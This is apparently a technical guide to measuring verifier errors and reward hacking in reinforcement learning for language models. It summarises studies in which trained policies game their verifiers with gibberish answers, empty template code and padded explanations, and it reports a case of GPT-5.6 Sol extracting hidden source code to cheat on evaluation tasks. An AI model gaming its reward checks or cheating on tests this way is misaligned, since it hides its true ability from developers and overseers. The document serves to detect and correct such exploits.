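The false-acceptance rate depends only on the wrong responses, and the false-rejection rate only on the correct ones, so the sample needs enough of each. Suppose reviewers label 500 responses and find 300 wrong and 200 correct. If the held-out verifier rejects all 300 wrong ones, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of f, the chance of no false acceptances in 300 tries is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when f is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no errors appear, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of responses, so no false rejections among the 200 correct responses would give a bound of 1.5%.

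This calculation treats the 300 wrong responses as independent. If they are ten responses to each of 30 tasks, and the verifier's errors tend to affect every response to a task, the sample provides little more information than 30 independent responses would, and the bound is nearly 10%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of wrong response that the sampled policies produce.

Many papers report precision and recall instead of error rates. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the false-rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so it also depends on how often the policy is right. A verifier with a 5% false-acceptance rate and an 8% false-rejection rate has 99% precision when the policy is right 80% of the time, but 67% when the policy is right 10% of the time. A fairly lax verifier can therefore still have high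 precision on a strong model's responses.

### Correcting the score

Known error rates allow a developer to estimate the true success rate from the pass rate. Let s be the true success rate, f the false-acceptance rate and g the false-rejection rate. The verifier passes a share 1 − g of the correct responses and a share f of the wrong ones, so the pass rate is s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives

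s = (pass rate − f) / (1 − f − g).

This is the backward correction from the section on exploiting verifier errors, applied to the average verdict instead of to each reward. With a pass rate of 42%, f at 5% and g at 8%, the corrected success rate is (0.42 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.08), or about 42.5%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If training has raised f to 15%, the same pass rate corresponds to a success rate of about 35%. A developer who still used 5% for f would overstate the policy's success rate by more than 7 points.

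The error rates are estimates too. If the 5% comes from 15 false acceptances among 300 wrong responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, which puts the corrected success rate between 40% and 44%.

If reviewers label new responses after training, they don't have to assume that the old rates still hold. They can sample accepted and rejected responses from the trained policy separately. Suppose they find that 77% of 200 accepted responses and 5% of 100 rejected ones are correct. If the verifier passes 42% of all responses, the estimated success rate is 0.42 × 0.77 + 0.58 × 0.05, or about 35%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. These 300 labels would reveal the change in f, which the original test could not have predicted.

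### Why accuracy on ordinary responses is not enough

A verifier can become more accurate on a fixed test and still become easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found a clear case of this in mathematics. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled the responses by comparing them with the known answers. Two people checked 200 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

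Three widely used rule-based checkers had over 99% precision on responses from a strong reasoning model, but on the hardest dataset they rejected about 22% of correct answers, mostly because of unexpected formats. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers in which a small language model re-examines the responses that the rules reject. One used an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same model fine-tuned to verify answers. Fine-tuning raised precision on the rejected responses from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

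They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO against each hybrid. At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o scored responses to 1,000 of the training problems as an outside reference. When the hybrid included the off-the-shelf model, the reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close. When it included the fine-tuned one, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations but GPT-4o's score did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed.

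Peak scores don't show this. Average benchmark accuracy peaked at 58.1% in the collapsed run and 58.3% in the run with the off-the-shelf model, compared with 55.1% with rules alone. A third hybrid used another fine-tuned model, general-verifier, which had much better precision (0.90) and recall (0.86) on the fixed test than the other two models. That run peaked at 57.8%, so the model's advantage on the test brought no visible benefit in training.

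Huang and colleagues next tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer to about 471 problems. The table shows how often three of the verifiers accepted some of these kinds of answer.

| Verifier model | Opening that claims the answer is correct | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf DeepSeek | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
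| Same model, fine-tuned | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | No |

Fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable to two of these attacks but halved how often it accepted gibberish, one of the two tricks the policy used. The off-the-shelf model accepted every kind of attack in the table more than a fifth of the time, yet the policy trained against it never exploited it. An attack test can therefore show that a weakness exists, but not whether a policy will exploit it. Two xVerify verifiers, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the attacks listed in the paper's main results, so verifiers can be made much more robust.

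The collapse occurred in one of three runs that used a language model in the verifier. GPT-4o supplied both the original labels and the reference score, and the human check covered ordinary responses. Still, gibberish is easy to recognise as wrong, so the policy almost certainly exploited the verifier.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same fine-tuned verifier with others on about 4,000 expert-labelled science and mathematics questions. It compares verdicts on fixed responses, so it does not replicate the training result, but it does show how much accuracy depends on the subject. The best specialised verifier was right on 96% of chemistry responses and 89% overall, which implies about 79% in mathematics, because the four subjects have roughly equal numbers of questions. Results also changed with the input and the length of output allowed. A developer should test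 the held-out verifier on the intended subject, with the exact prompt and limits that the evaluation will use.

### Attacking the check with altered responses

Software engineers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of deliberately altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies the method to verifiers. It starts from tasks with known answers and generates completions that are wrong in specified ways, such as these:

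- A mathematics response mentions the right number early on and then gives a different final answer.
- A tool call, a structured request in which a model names a tool and its settings, has all the required fields but the wrong values.
- A program prints the expected output instead of returning it.

In the paper, each completion went through both a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one, with both verdicts logged. Over ten repetitions, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics responses, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. This is only weak evidence that the strict verifiers would catch new attacks, because the bugs, the attacks and the strict verifiers were all designed for the same study.

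Adding one requirement at a time is more informative because it shows which requirements reject wrong responses. The buggy mathematics verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory final answers had no further effect, and tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the rest. For code, ignoring printed output reduced false acceptances from 55 in 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced them to zero.

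The same attacks can expose weaknesses in a checker that looks excellent on ordinary responses. Math-verify, an open-source program, was one of the three rule-based checkers with over 99% precision in the study by Huang and colleagues. In the fuzzing study, it accepted 10 of 60 altered responses that counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number in the text but no marked final answer. Accepting them was an error if the prompt asked for a marked final answer. Otherwise, the stricter rule adds a requirement that wasn't in the prompt.

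A second checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, rejected all 60 of these responses and accepted all 40 correct ones. It failed to parse more responses than math-verify did, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the sample lacked. A third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. The set contained no correct tool calls, so a program that rejected everything would have had the same result. An attack set should therefore include correct responses, and the results should count parsing failures separately from responses that were parsed and rejected.

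Attacks become more effective when each round builds on the last. The fuzzing program kept the wrong responses that got past a buggy verifier and altered them again. After one such round, every new case passed the buggy verifier and failed the strict one. The same procedure works on a held-out verifier, but a person or an exact check has to confirm that each response is wrong.

### Altering solutions that are known to be correct

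Fuzzing can also start from a correct solution, which makes it easy to test both kinds of error. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Human annotators wrote a correct sequence of actions for each task. The verifier compares this sequence with the agent's actions, counting only those that change something, such as sending an email. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge flexible ones such as the wording.

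To test this verifier, they altered the annotators' sequences in ways that should or should not matter, and checked whether its verdicts changed accordingly. For example, rewording a reply should leave the verdict unchanged, but sending the reply to the wrong person should lead to a rejection. Similarly, the verifier should still accept a sequence after two independent messages are swapped, but reject one in which the agent forwards a password before receiving it. The correct verdict is known for each alteration, so nobody has to label it.

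Froger and colleagues note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do, so they also labelled 450 real sequences by hand. Their verifier agreed with 98% of the labels (precision 0.99, recall 0.95). A simpler verifier, in which the same language model read all the actions and criteria at once, agreed with 72% (precision 0.53, recall 0.83). By these figures, the simpler verifier accepted about a third of the wrong sequences, while theirs accepted fewer than 1%.

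Reinforcement learning nevertheless exposed a flaw in an initial version of the verifier. In tasks that ask the agent to look something up, only the final message to the user counts, so the verdict depends heavily on the language model. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated template code that contained no answer, and the language model accepted it. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

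A list of sensible alterations would probably not include meaningless template code. Responses from optimised policies can reveal such exploits, which is the practical reason for including them. A developer who finds one can add it to the attack set for future verifiers.

### An experiment with an exact standard

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests verifiers on a task where a computer can work out the true score of every response. The model sees an access policy, an AI agent's request, and the policy's decision to allow or block that request, and it has to explain the decision.

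Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data contains passwords. There are only 124,416 combinations, so the researchers could compute the policy's decision for each one and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that determines the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. For example, if a policy blocks any request that sends passwords to a public website, then "contains passwords" and "public website" together form such a reason.

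The exact score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single such reason that the explanation covers. In the password example, citing only the two relevant features gives a score of 1. Citing all ten gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.33.

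The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers. One, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features determine the decision, so it gives both explanations full marks. Another, the outcome-only verifier, checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.

Before any training, the researchers tested each verifier on explanations written to cite particular features, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. They measured selection error, which is how often a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie in the verifier's scores counts as half an error. The selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy and 0.504, about chance level, for the outcome-only verifier.

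Selection error is a good measure for GRPO because GRPO compares responses within a group. A verifier that scores every response 0.3 too low has a large average error but no selection error. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the selection error between correct and wrong responses is the average of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, so it adds no information beyond those two rates. It is more useful for graded scores, such as those from a rubric.

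They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact verifier also scored every response, but its scores were not used as reward. The table shows some of the results on 96 test cases from policies outside the training set. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Training verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
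|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses closely related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the proxy but 0.55 on the exact verifier. Explanations did not get longer in words, so monitoring their length would not have caught the padding.

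The outcome-only verifier had by far the highest selection error but did less damage, because it soon gave every response full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all responses in the group had the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. A language model used as judge had a selection error of 0.090 on the training policies, and the model trained with it finished at 0.865, level with the exact runs. This judge ranked explanations well, although the researchers had expected it to be exploited because it scored them too generously at the start.

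The researchers fitted a formula in which the loss of true score is proportional to the selection error times the share of training steps with any learning signal. The constant of proportionality was 2.3 times as large for "optimistic" verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, as for "pessimistic" ones. They therefore advise developers who must choose between the two to use a pessimistic verifier. The evidence in the table is mixed, because the verifier that randomly misreads features is pessimistic but did about as much damage as the sufficiency proxy.

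The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training settings, recording their predictions in advance. The sufficiency proxy overrated explanations in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. Models trained on it finished below the corresponding exact run in all ten comparisons, seven of them by more than two standard errors. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm at a given selection error, but this time 15% misreading lowered scores by less than 0.02.

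The size of the damage did not replicate. Training on the sufficiency proxy reduced performance by 0.218 on average in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repetitions. For the first repetition, the original formula predicted a drop of 0.311, but the researchers observed 0.084. They ruled out the number of trained parameters and their numerical precision as explanations for the difference, and the cause remains unknown.

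They also report that the exploit works only if the model is capable enough. With Phi-3.5-mini, the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 after more preliminary training, but the two figures differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so the increase could be due to chance. When they doubled the length of the weaker model's run, the loss disappeared. The test before training is therefore useful for spotting a risky verifier, but not for predicting how much harm it will do.

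Even an exact score can hide an exploit if it combines different errors. On five real access policies that the models had never seen, the model trained on the sufficiency proxy had the highest combined score of the six models, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, and its recall of 0.965 made up for a precision of 0.702. The differences in the combined score were within the margin of error, but a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect that the model was citing unnecessary features. For the same reason, a test of a held-out verifier should report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

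### When the check is too strict

A verifier that rejects correct responses makes a policy look worse than it is, and adding tests can cause this problem. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 repair tasks that METR used in its study of maintainers, shows how long such errors can go unnoticed. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after reviewing an older benchmark for faulty tasks, and it was widely used by developers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop using it.

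Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required specific function names that the prompt did not give, and in 18.8%, they checked unrelated features from other code changes, so a correct solution could fail either kind of test.

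Reviewing repeated failures is an efficient way to find faulty tests, but it can't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. The human review in *EvilGenie* has the same limitation because it concentrated on flagged submissions. To estimate a rate, reviewers also need a random sample of the remaining cases.

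Tests like these can also reward memorisation. A model that saw the original fix during training can reproduce the function name the test requires, while a model that solves the problem independently has to guess it. According to Whale Alert, the audit found several leading models reproducing the exact fixes. An overly strict held-out verifier can therefore reject correct independent solutions and pass memorised ones.

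OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it with an automated process that examined models' attempts, task descriptions and failure records. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI found about 30% of the tasks too strict, too vague or misleading, and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of the benchmark's tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used.

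If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a model that solves all the others scores 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% pass rate must come from broken tasks. That is hard to explain if "broken" means that an honest solution always fails. Some of these tasks may only be vague, so a good guess can pass them. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

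Strict tests can also miss errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. The same tests therefore reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones, and adding more tests would fix only the second problem. To fix the first, a developer has to compare each test with the prompt and remove any requirement that the prompt doesn't state. It is best to do this before seeing the trained policy's results, because afterward the developer may be tempted to discard only the tests that the policy fails.

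## Measuring the gap between the two verifiers and interpreting it

Once a developer knows roughly how often the held-out verifier errs, they can use it to judge a training run:

1. Before training, choose a set of new tasks, the sampling settings and the checkpoints to evaluate, including the starting model.
2. At each checkpoint, sample responses to those tasks and run both verifiers on every response.
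3. Count the responses that only the training verifier passes and those that only the held-out verifier passes.
4. Report the gap at each checkpoint and how much it has changed since the start.

The change in the gap during training is more informative than its size, because a stricter verifier gives lower scores even before training. In the first section's example with 1,000 responses, training can account for only 25 points of the final 30-point gap.

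Choosing the checkpoints in advance avoids the mistake of looking only at the best one and missing a later decline. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to repair software. With the original training tasks, the model's average score on a development set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80.

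### Calculating the gap

Let n be the number of responses, x the number that only the training verifier passes, and y the number that only the held-out verifier passes. The gap is (x − y)/n, since responses on which the verifiers agree cancel out. Its standard error is

√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n.

After training, the example has x = 300, y = 0 and n = 1,000, so the gap is 30 points, with a standard error of (√210)/1,000, or about 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points. The correct standard error is smaller because both verifiers judge the same responses, so a lucky or unlucky sample tends to raise or lower both scores together.

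The 5-point gap before training has a standard error of 0.7 points. If the two sets of responses are independent, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(1.4² + 0.7²), or about 1.6 points. The gap then grew by 25 points, give or take about 3 (two standard errors).

As with the error rates in the previous section, several responses to one task can give less information than independent ones. With five responses to each of 200 tasks, the error after training could be as high as 3.2 points, so it is safer to calculate the gap for each task and estimate the error from the spread of those 200 gaps.

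It helps to report x and y separately because y is not always zero. In one task that Zhang and colleagues examined, a programmer had asked for a warning when users of a software library called an outdated feature. The request didn't specify the wording, but a test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight responses in one training group added a warning. Two used that sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test. A held-out verifier without the test would pass six of the eight, giving a gap of −50 points. A few tasks like this can offset false acceptances on other tasks and so hide them in the overall gap.

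The gap can also grow because the policy passes more often. If the held-out verifier always rejects 15% of the responses that the training verifier accepts, a rise in the training pass rate from 40% to 60% widens the gap from 6 points to 9. The developer should also report the share of accepted responses that the held-out verifier rejects. In the example with 1,000 responses, that share rose from 11% to 42%, so the higher pass rate explains little of the growth in the gap.

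A log of training rewards can't replace running both verifiers on the same responses. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 13% of its value between steps 250 and 450, while its reported training reward fell by only 3%. The two diverged because the training program retired tasks once the model solved them eight times out of eight and kept counting them as solved, even as the model was forgetting how to do them. When the researchers retested a sample of the retired tasks, the model's average reward on them had fallen from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. Without that test, the gap could have been mistaken for verifier overfitting.

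### Variation between training runs

The standard error above covers only the random variation from sampling one policy. Training again with a different random seed produces a different policy, which may use a different shortcut or none. For a claim about the training method, each run should count as one observation. If the gap grows by 22, 22, 24, 27 and 30 points in five runs, the average is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21 to 29.

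Detecting small differences takes many more runs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), when scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, supporting a claimed gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per condition, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. These numbers match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which is about 15.7σ²/δ² runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect.

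The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ. If σ were 1 point instead of 5, four runs per condition would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. A developer should therefore estimate σ from their own runs, not from the variation between prompts within one evaluation, which is a different quantity.

### A control run rewarded by the stricter check

A growing gap doesn't prove that the weaker reward caused it. The best test is a control run that uses the stricter verifier as the reward and keeps the model, tasks, seeds and number of steps the same. If the gap grows in the main run but not in the control, the choice of reward caused the growth. Helff and colleagues used this design with their renamed logic tasks.

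Comparing training rewards between the two verifiers can be misleading, because the stricter one gives less reward for the same work. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 512 repair tasks, then repeated the training with extra tests on 143 of them. On those 143 tasks, the reward was about 13 points lower with the extra tests. The researchers then applied the extra tests to patches from the runs that had never used them. The reward for these patches fell by about as much, so nearly all of the 13-point difference came from the tests rather than from a change in the policy. In the two seeds they could compare, the policy trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

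The control run has an advantage under the stricter check because it was trained on rewards from that check. Deciding which policy is really better therefore requires a third check or a review of both policies' responses.

### Four explanations for a gap

The same gap can have several causes, and each calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| The policy exploits the training verifier | The share of accepted responses that fail the held-out check grows in the main run but not in the control, and the failing responses rely on something the training verifier misses |
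| The policy honestly fails harder cases | The responses attempt the whole task, and the control run fails the same cases about as often |
| The held-out verifier makes errors | Reviewers find that many of the responses it rejected are correct |
| The format of the answers has changed | The gap shrinks when the held-out verifier reads the same answers more tolerantly |

Exploitation and honest failure are the hardest to tell apart, because a policy usually masters easy cases first. A model that learns to handle lists of odd length before lists of even length will temporarily widen the gap, even if it is progressing toward a complete solution. Later checkpoints help, because a model that isn't exploiting the training verifier starts to pass the harder cases too. But if the control run never passes them either, the model probably lacks the skill, which seems to explain much of the gap in SpecBench.

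One small run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how much a change of format can widen the gap. The prompt required a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answer between tags, but the reward accepted the right number anywhere in the response. Over 100 steps, the reward rose from 38% to 50%, and the share of responses whose last number was correct rose from 26% to 34%. Meanwhile, the share that used the tags fell from 39% to 6%. A held-out verifier that checked only between the tags would have shown a collapse and a gap of more than 40 points, although the model was getting slightly better at the mathematics. Leaving out the tags is a fault, since the prompt required them, but it should be counted separately from wrong answers.

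Sampling settings can have a similar effect. In another run of the same experiment, accuracy rose from 27% to 33% when the model sampled its words at random, but fell from 46% to 32% when it always chose the most probable one. The second pair of figures comes from only 50 problems and a different scorer, so the fall may be partly noise.

A gap often has several causes at once, and reading a random sample of the responses that only the training verifier passed gives an estimate of each. Suppose reviewers read 60 of 300 such responses and find that 30 use a shortcut, 12 are honest but incomplete attempts, 12 are correct but were wrongly rejected by the held-out verifier, and 6 are correct but in a format it couldn't parse. Shortcuts then account for 15 points of the 30-point gap, with a margin of error of about 4. Honest failures and wrongful rejections account for 6 points each, and format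 problems for 3. Repeating this for the starting model shows which part has grown.

### An experiment with two sets of tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the control design on MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per problem, most of them generated automatically. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five more with the same seeds used the MBPP+ tests. Zhang then scored all the models with the stricter kind of test on 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection.

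The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on MBPP+ tests. On the new problems, however, the MBPP+ group scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang fixed before the experiment. Both groups improved by 2 to 3 points on the MBPP problems, so the small difference doesn't mean that both failed to learn. The comparison even favored the MBPP+ group, since its reward came from the same kind of test used in the comparison.

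Most of the extra reward is therefore due to the tests rather than the models. About 8.8% of all responses generated during training on the original tests passed those tests but failed the extra ones, which alone is enough to explain the 8.37 points.

Zhang also predicted which problems would produce these apparent false acceptances. In an audit before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the corresponding share during training. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 46% of rewarded responses failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Half of the apparent false acceptances came from 18 problems. A developer can run this audit before reinforcement learning and use the results to decide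 which tests to repair first.

The share of rewarded responses that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise.

Failing the extra tests did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed them, using written rules for recognising faulty tests, and verified about 48% as wrong code. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in a few problems. Most of the rest involved faulty or unfair tests, such as these:

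- One problem asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution used to generate the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests require an answer that a correct program doesn't give. For "Aaa", they require 0 instead of 1.
- Another asks for the removal of names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also requires the remaining letters to be lowercase, which the problem never mentions, and 38 of 111 tests fail programs that follow the instructions.
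- A third specifies a whole number as input, but three of its tests supply decimals.

The verified share was 69% under the first version of the rules, then fell on two occasions as Zhang recognised more faulty tests. Without this audit, wrong code would have seemed to account for about twice as much of the gap as it did.

### Why that gap did not grow

Zhang concludes that the original tests selected mistakes the model was already making and did not introduce new ones. For 11 problems on which false acceptances persisted, Zhang sampled new solutions from the untrained models. On 9 of them, among the new solutions that passed only the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common as it was after training. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 verified wrong programs were different from one another, so the model had not settled on one trick.

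This result differs from the "python" collapse in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, although both involve persistent errors. This is probably because one habit satisfied the flawed rule on every arithmetic question, while MBPP's gaps are specific to individual problems. The same difference may also explain why the exploitation rate grew under a weak judge, since vague answers can satisfy many rubrics.

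The training was also light, since Zhang's counts imply that each run visited each problem only about three times. To test whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained two other models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, for 800 steps with three seeds per condition. Neither showed growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the experiment could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

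If the gap stays constant, training probably hasn't made exploitation more common. Differences between checkpoints are then fairly trustworthy, but the score itself is still too high. The reward can also still be flawed when the gap is constant. In about 12% of the groups where at least one response passed the original tests, every passing response failed the extra ones, so training reinforced only responses that the stricter tests rejected.

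An average near zero can also hide damage on particular tasks. The models trained on MBPP+ tests finished 1.6 points ahead on the 47 new problems that the audit flagged, and almost level on the others. This is weak evidence of damage on those problems, because five of them accounted for 60% of the difference, Zhang found it only after seeing the data, and the DeepSeek models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

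The experiments cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and at most 800 training steps. They don't rule out that a larger model trained for longer would exploit the same errors.

### Larger models and real software

The SWE-Gym experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the same pattern in a larger model. On the 143 tasks, their extra tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the original tests, and this share changed little during training. Training with the extra tests changed held-out scores by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, but this result is inconclusive because both changes are well within the variation between three seeds. The benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the policy wrote fewer of them.

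*Arctic-SWE* found a clearer benefit. Its researchers trained two models on 4,889 repair tasks whose tests they had judged too loose, one with the original tests and the other with stronger ones. By step 200, the model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. During training, the model with stronger tests appeared to learn more slowly. It had mastered 29% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 41% for the other model, because the original tests accepted some incorrect solutions.

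The two studies may disagree because the stronger tests covered every task in *Arctic-SWE* but only about a quarter of the tasks in the other experiment, where they caught about a quarter of the false acceptances. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since *Arctic-SWE* compared single runs and the standard deviations between seeds in the other experiment ranged from 1 to almost 4 points. The run with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint compared, but checkpoints from one run are not independent.

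False rejections may matter as much as false acceptances. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Training on an audited set of the same size and difficulty raised held-out scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Readers would see this benefit only if the held-out verifier accepted the correct fixes and the developer reported y separately, not just the gap x − y.

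### When a different result is not a wrong one

A strict verifier for code can compare a patch's behaviour with that of a reference fix, which requires no new expected answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the resulting gap depends on what counts as a wrong patch.

Rajan examined accepted patches from the data used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All of them had passed their tests. The audit ran 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix alongside it:

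| Reason to count a patch as wrong | Share of the 873 patches |
|---|---|
| It behaves differently from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
| It behaves differently on an input that the task describes | 19.4% |
| A language model reviewing those differences judges the patch wrong | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches in the middle row, the reviewing model classified 91 as harmless, for example because they returned the same items in a different order, and 18 as unclear. The final figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across other model reviews, but no person labelled the cases. A developer who counted every difference as an error would have reported a gap about nine times as large as the gap after review.

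Rajan also measured how many tasks a model could pass with a wrong patch if it deliberately tried to. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22.4%. This corrects the 28.5% quoted in the previous section, which came from an earlier version of the audit that included three tasks where the supposed exploits were correct fixes. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8%, but only 32.0% when it couldn't see part of the reference fix. As with other attack tests, these rates don't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

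High pass rates on exploitable tasks are weak evidence that models exploit them. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Much of this difference was because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass, with or without an exploit. When Rajan compared them only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the difference was no longer statistically clear, though a modest effect remained when three attacks were combined.

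### Scoring responses that cheat

When a stricter check shows that a policy cheated, evaluators have to decide how to score the response. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, solves 30 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those tasks are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

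| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

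In measuring the gap between the verifiers, developers should by default count detected cheating as failure, because the aim is to find out how often the policy does the task. They should choose the rule for counting cheating before seeing the results, and publish the number of cheating attempts so that readers can recalculate the score under another rule.

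## Keeping the verifier held out and acting when a model fails it

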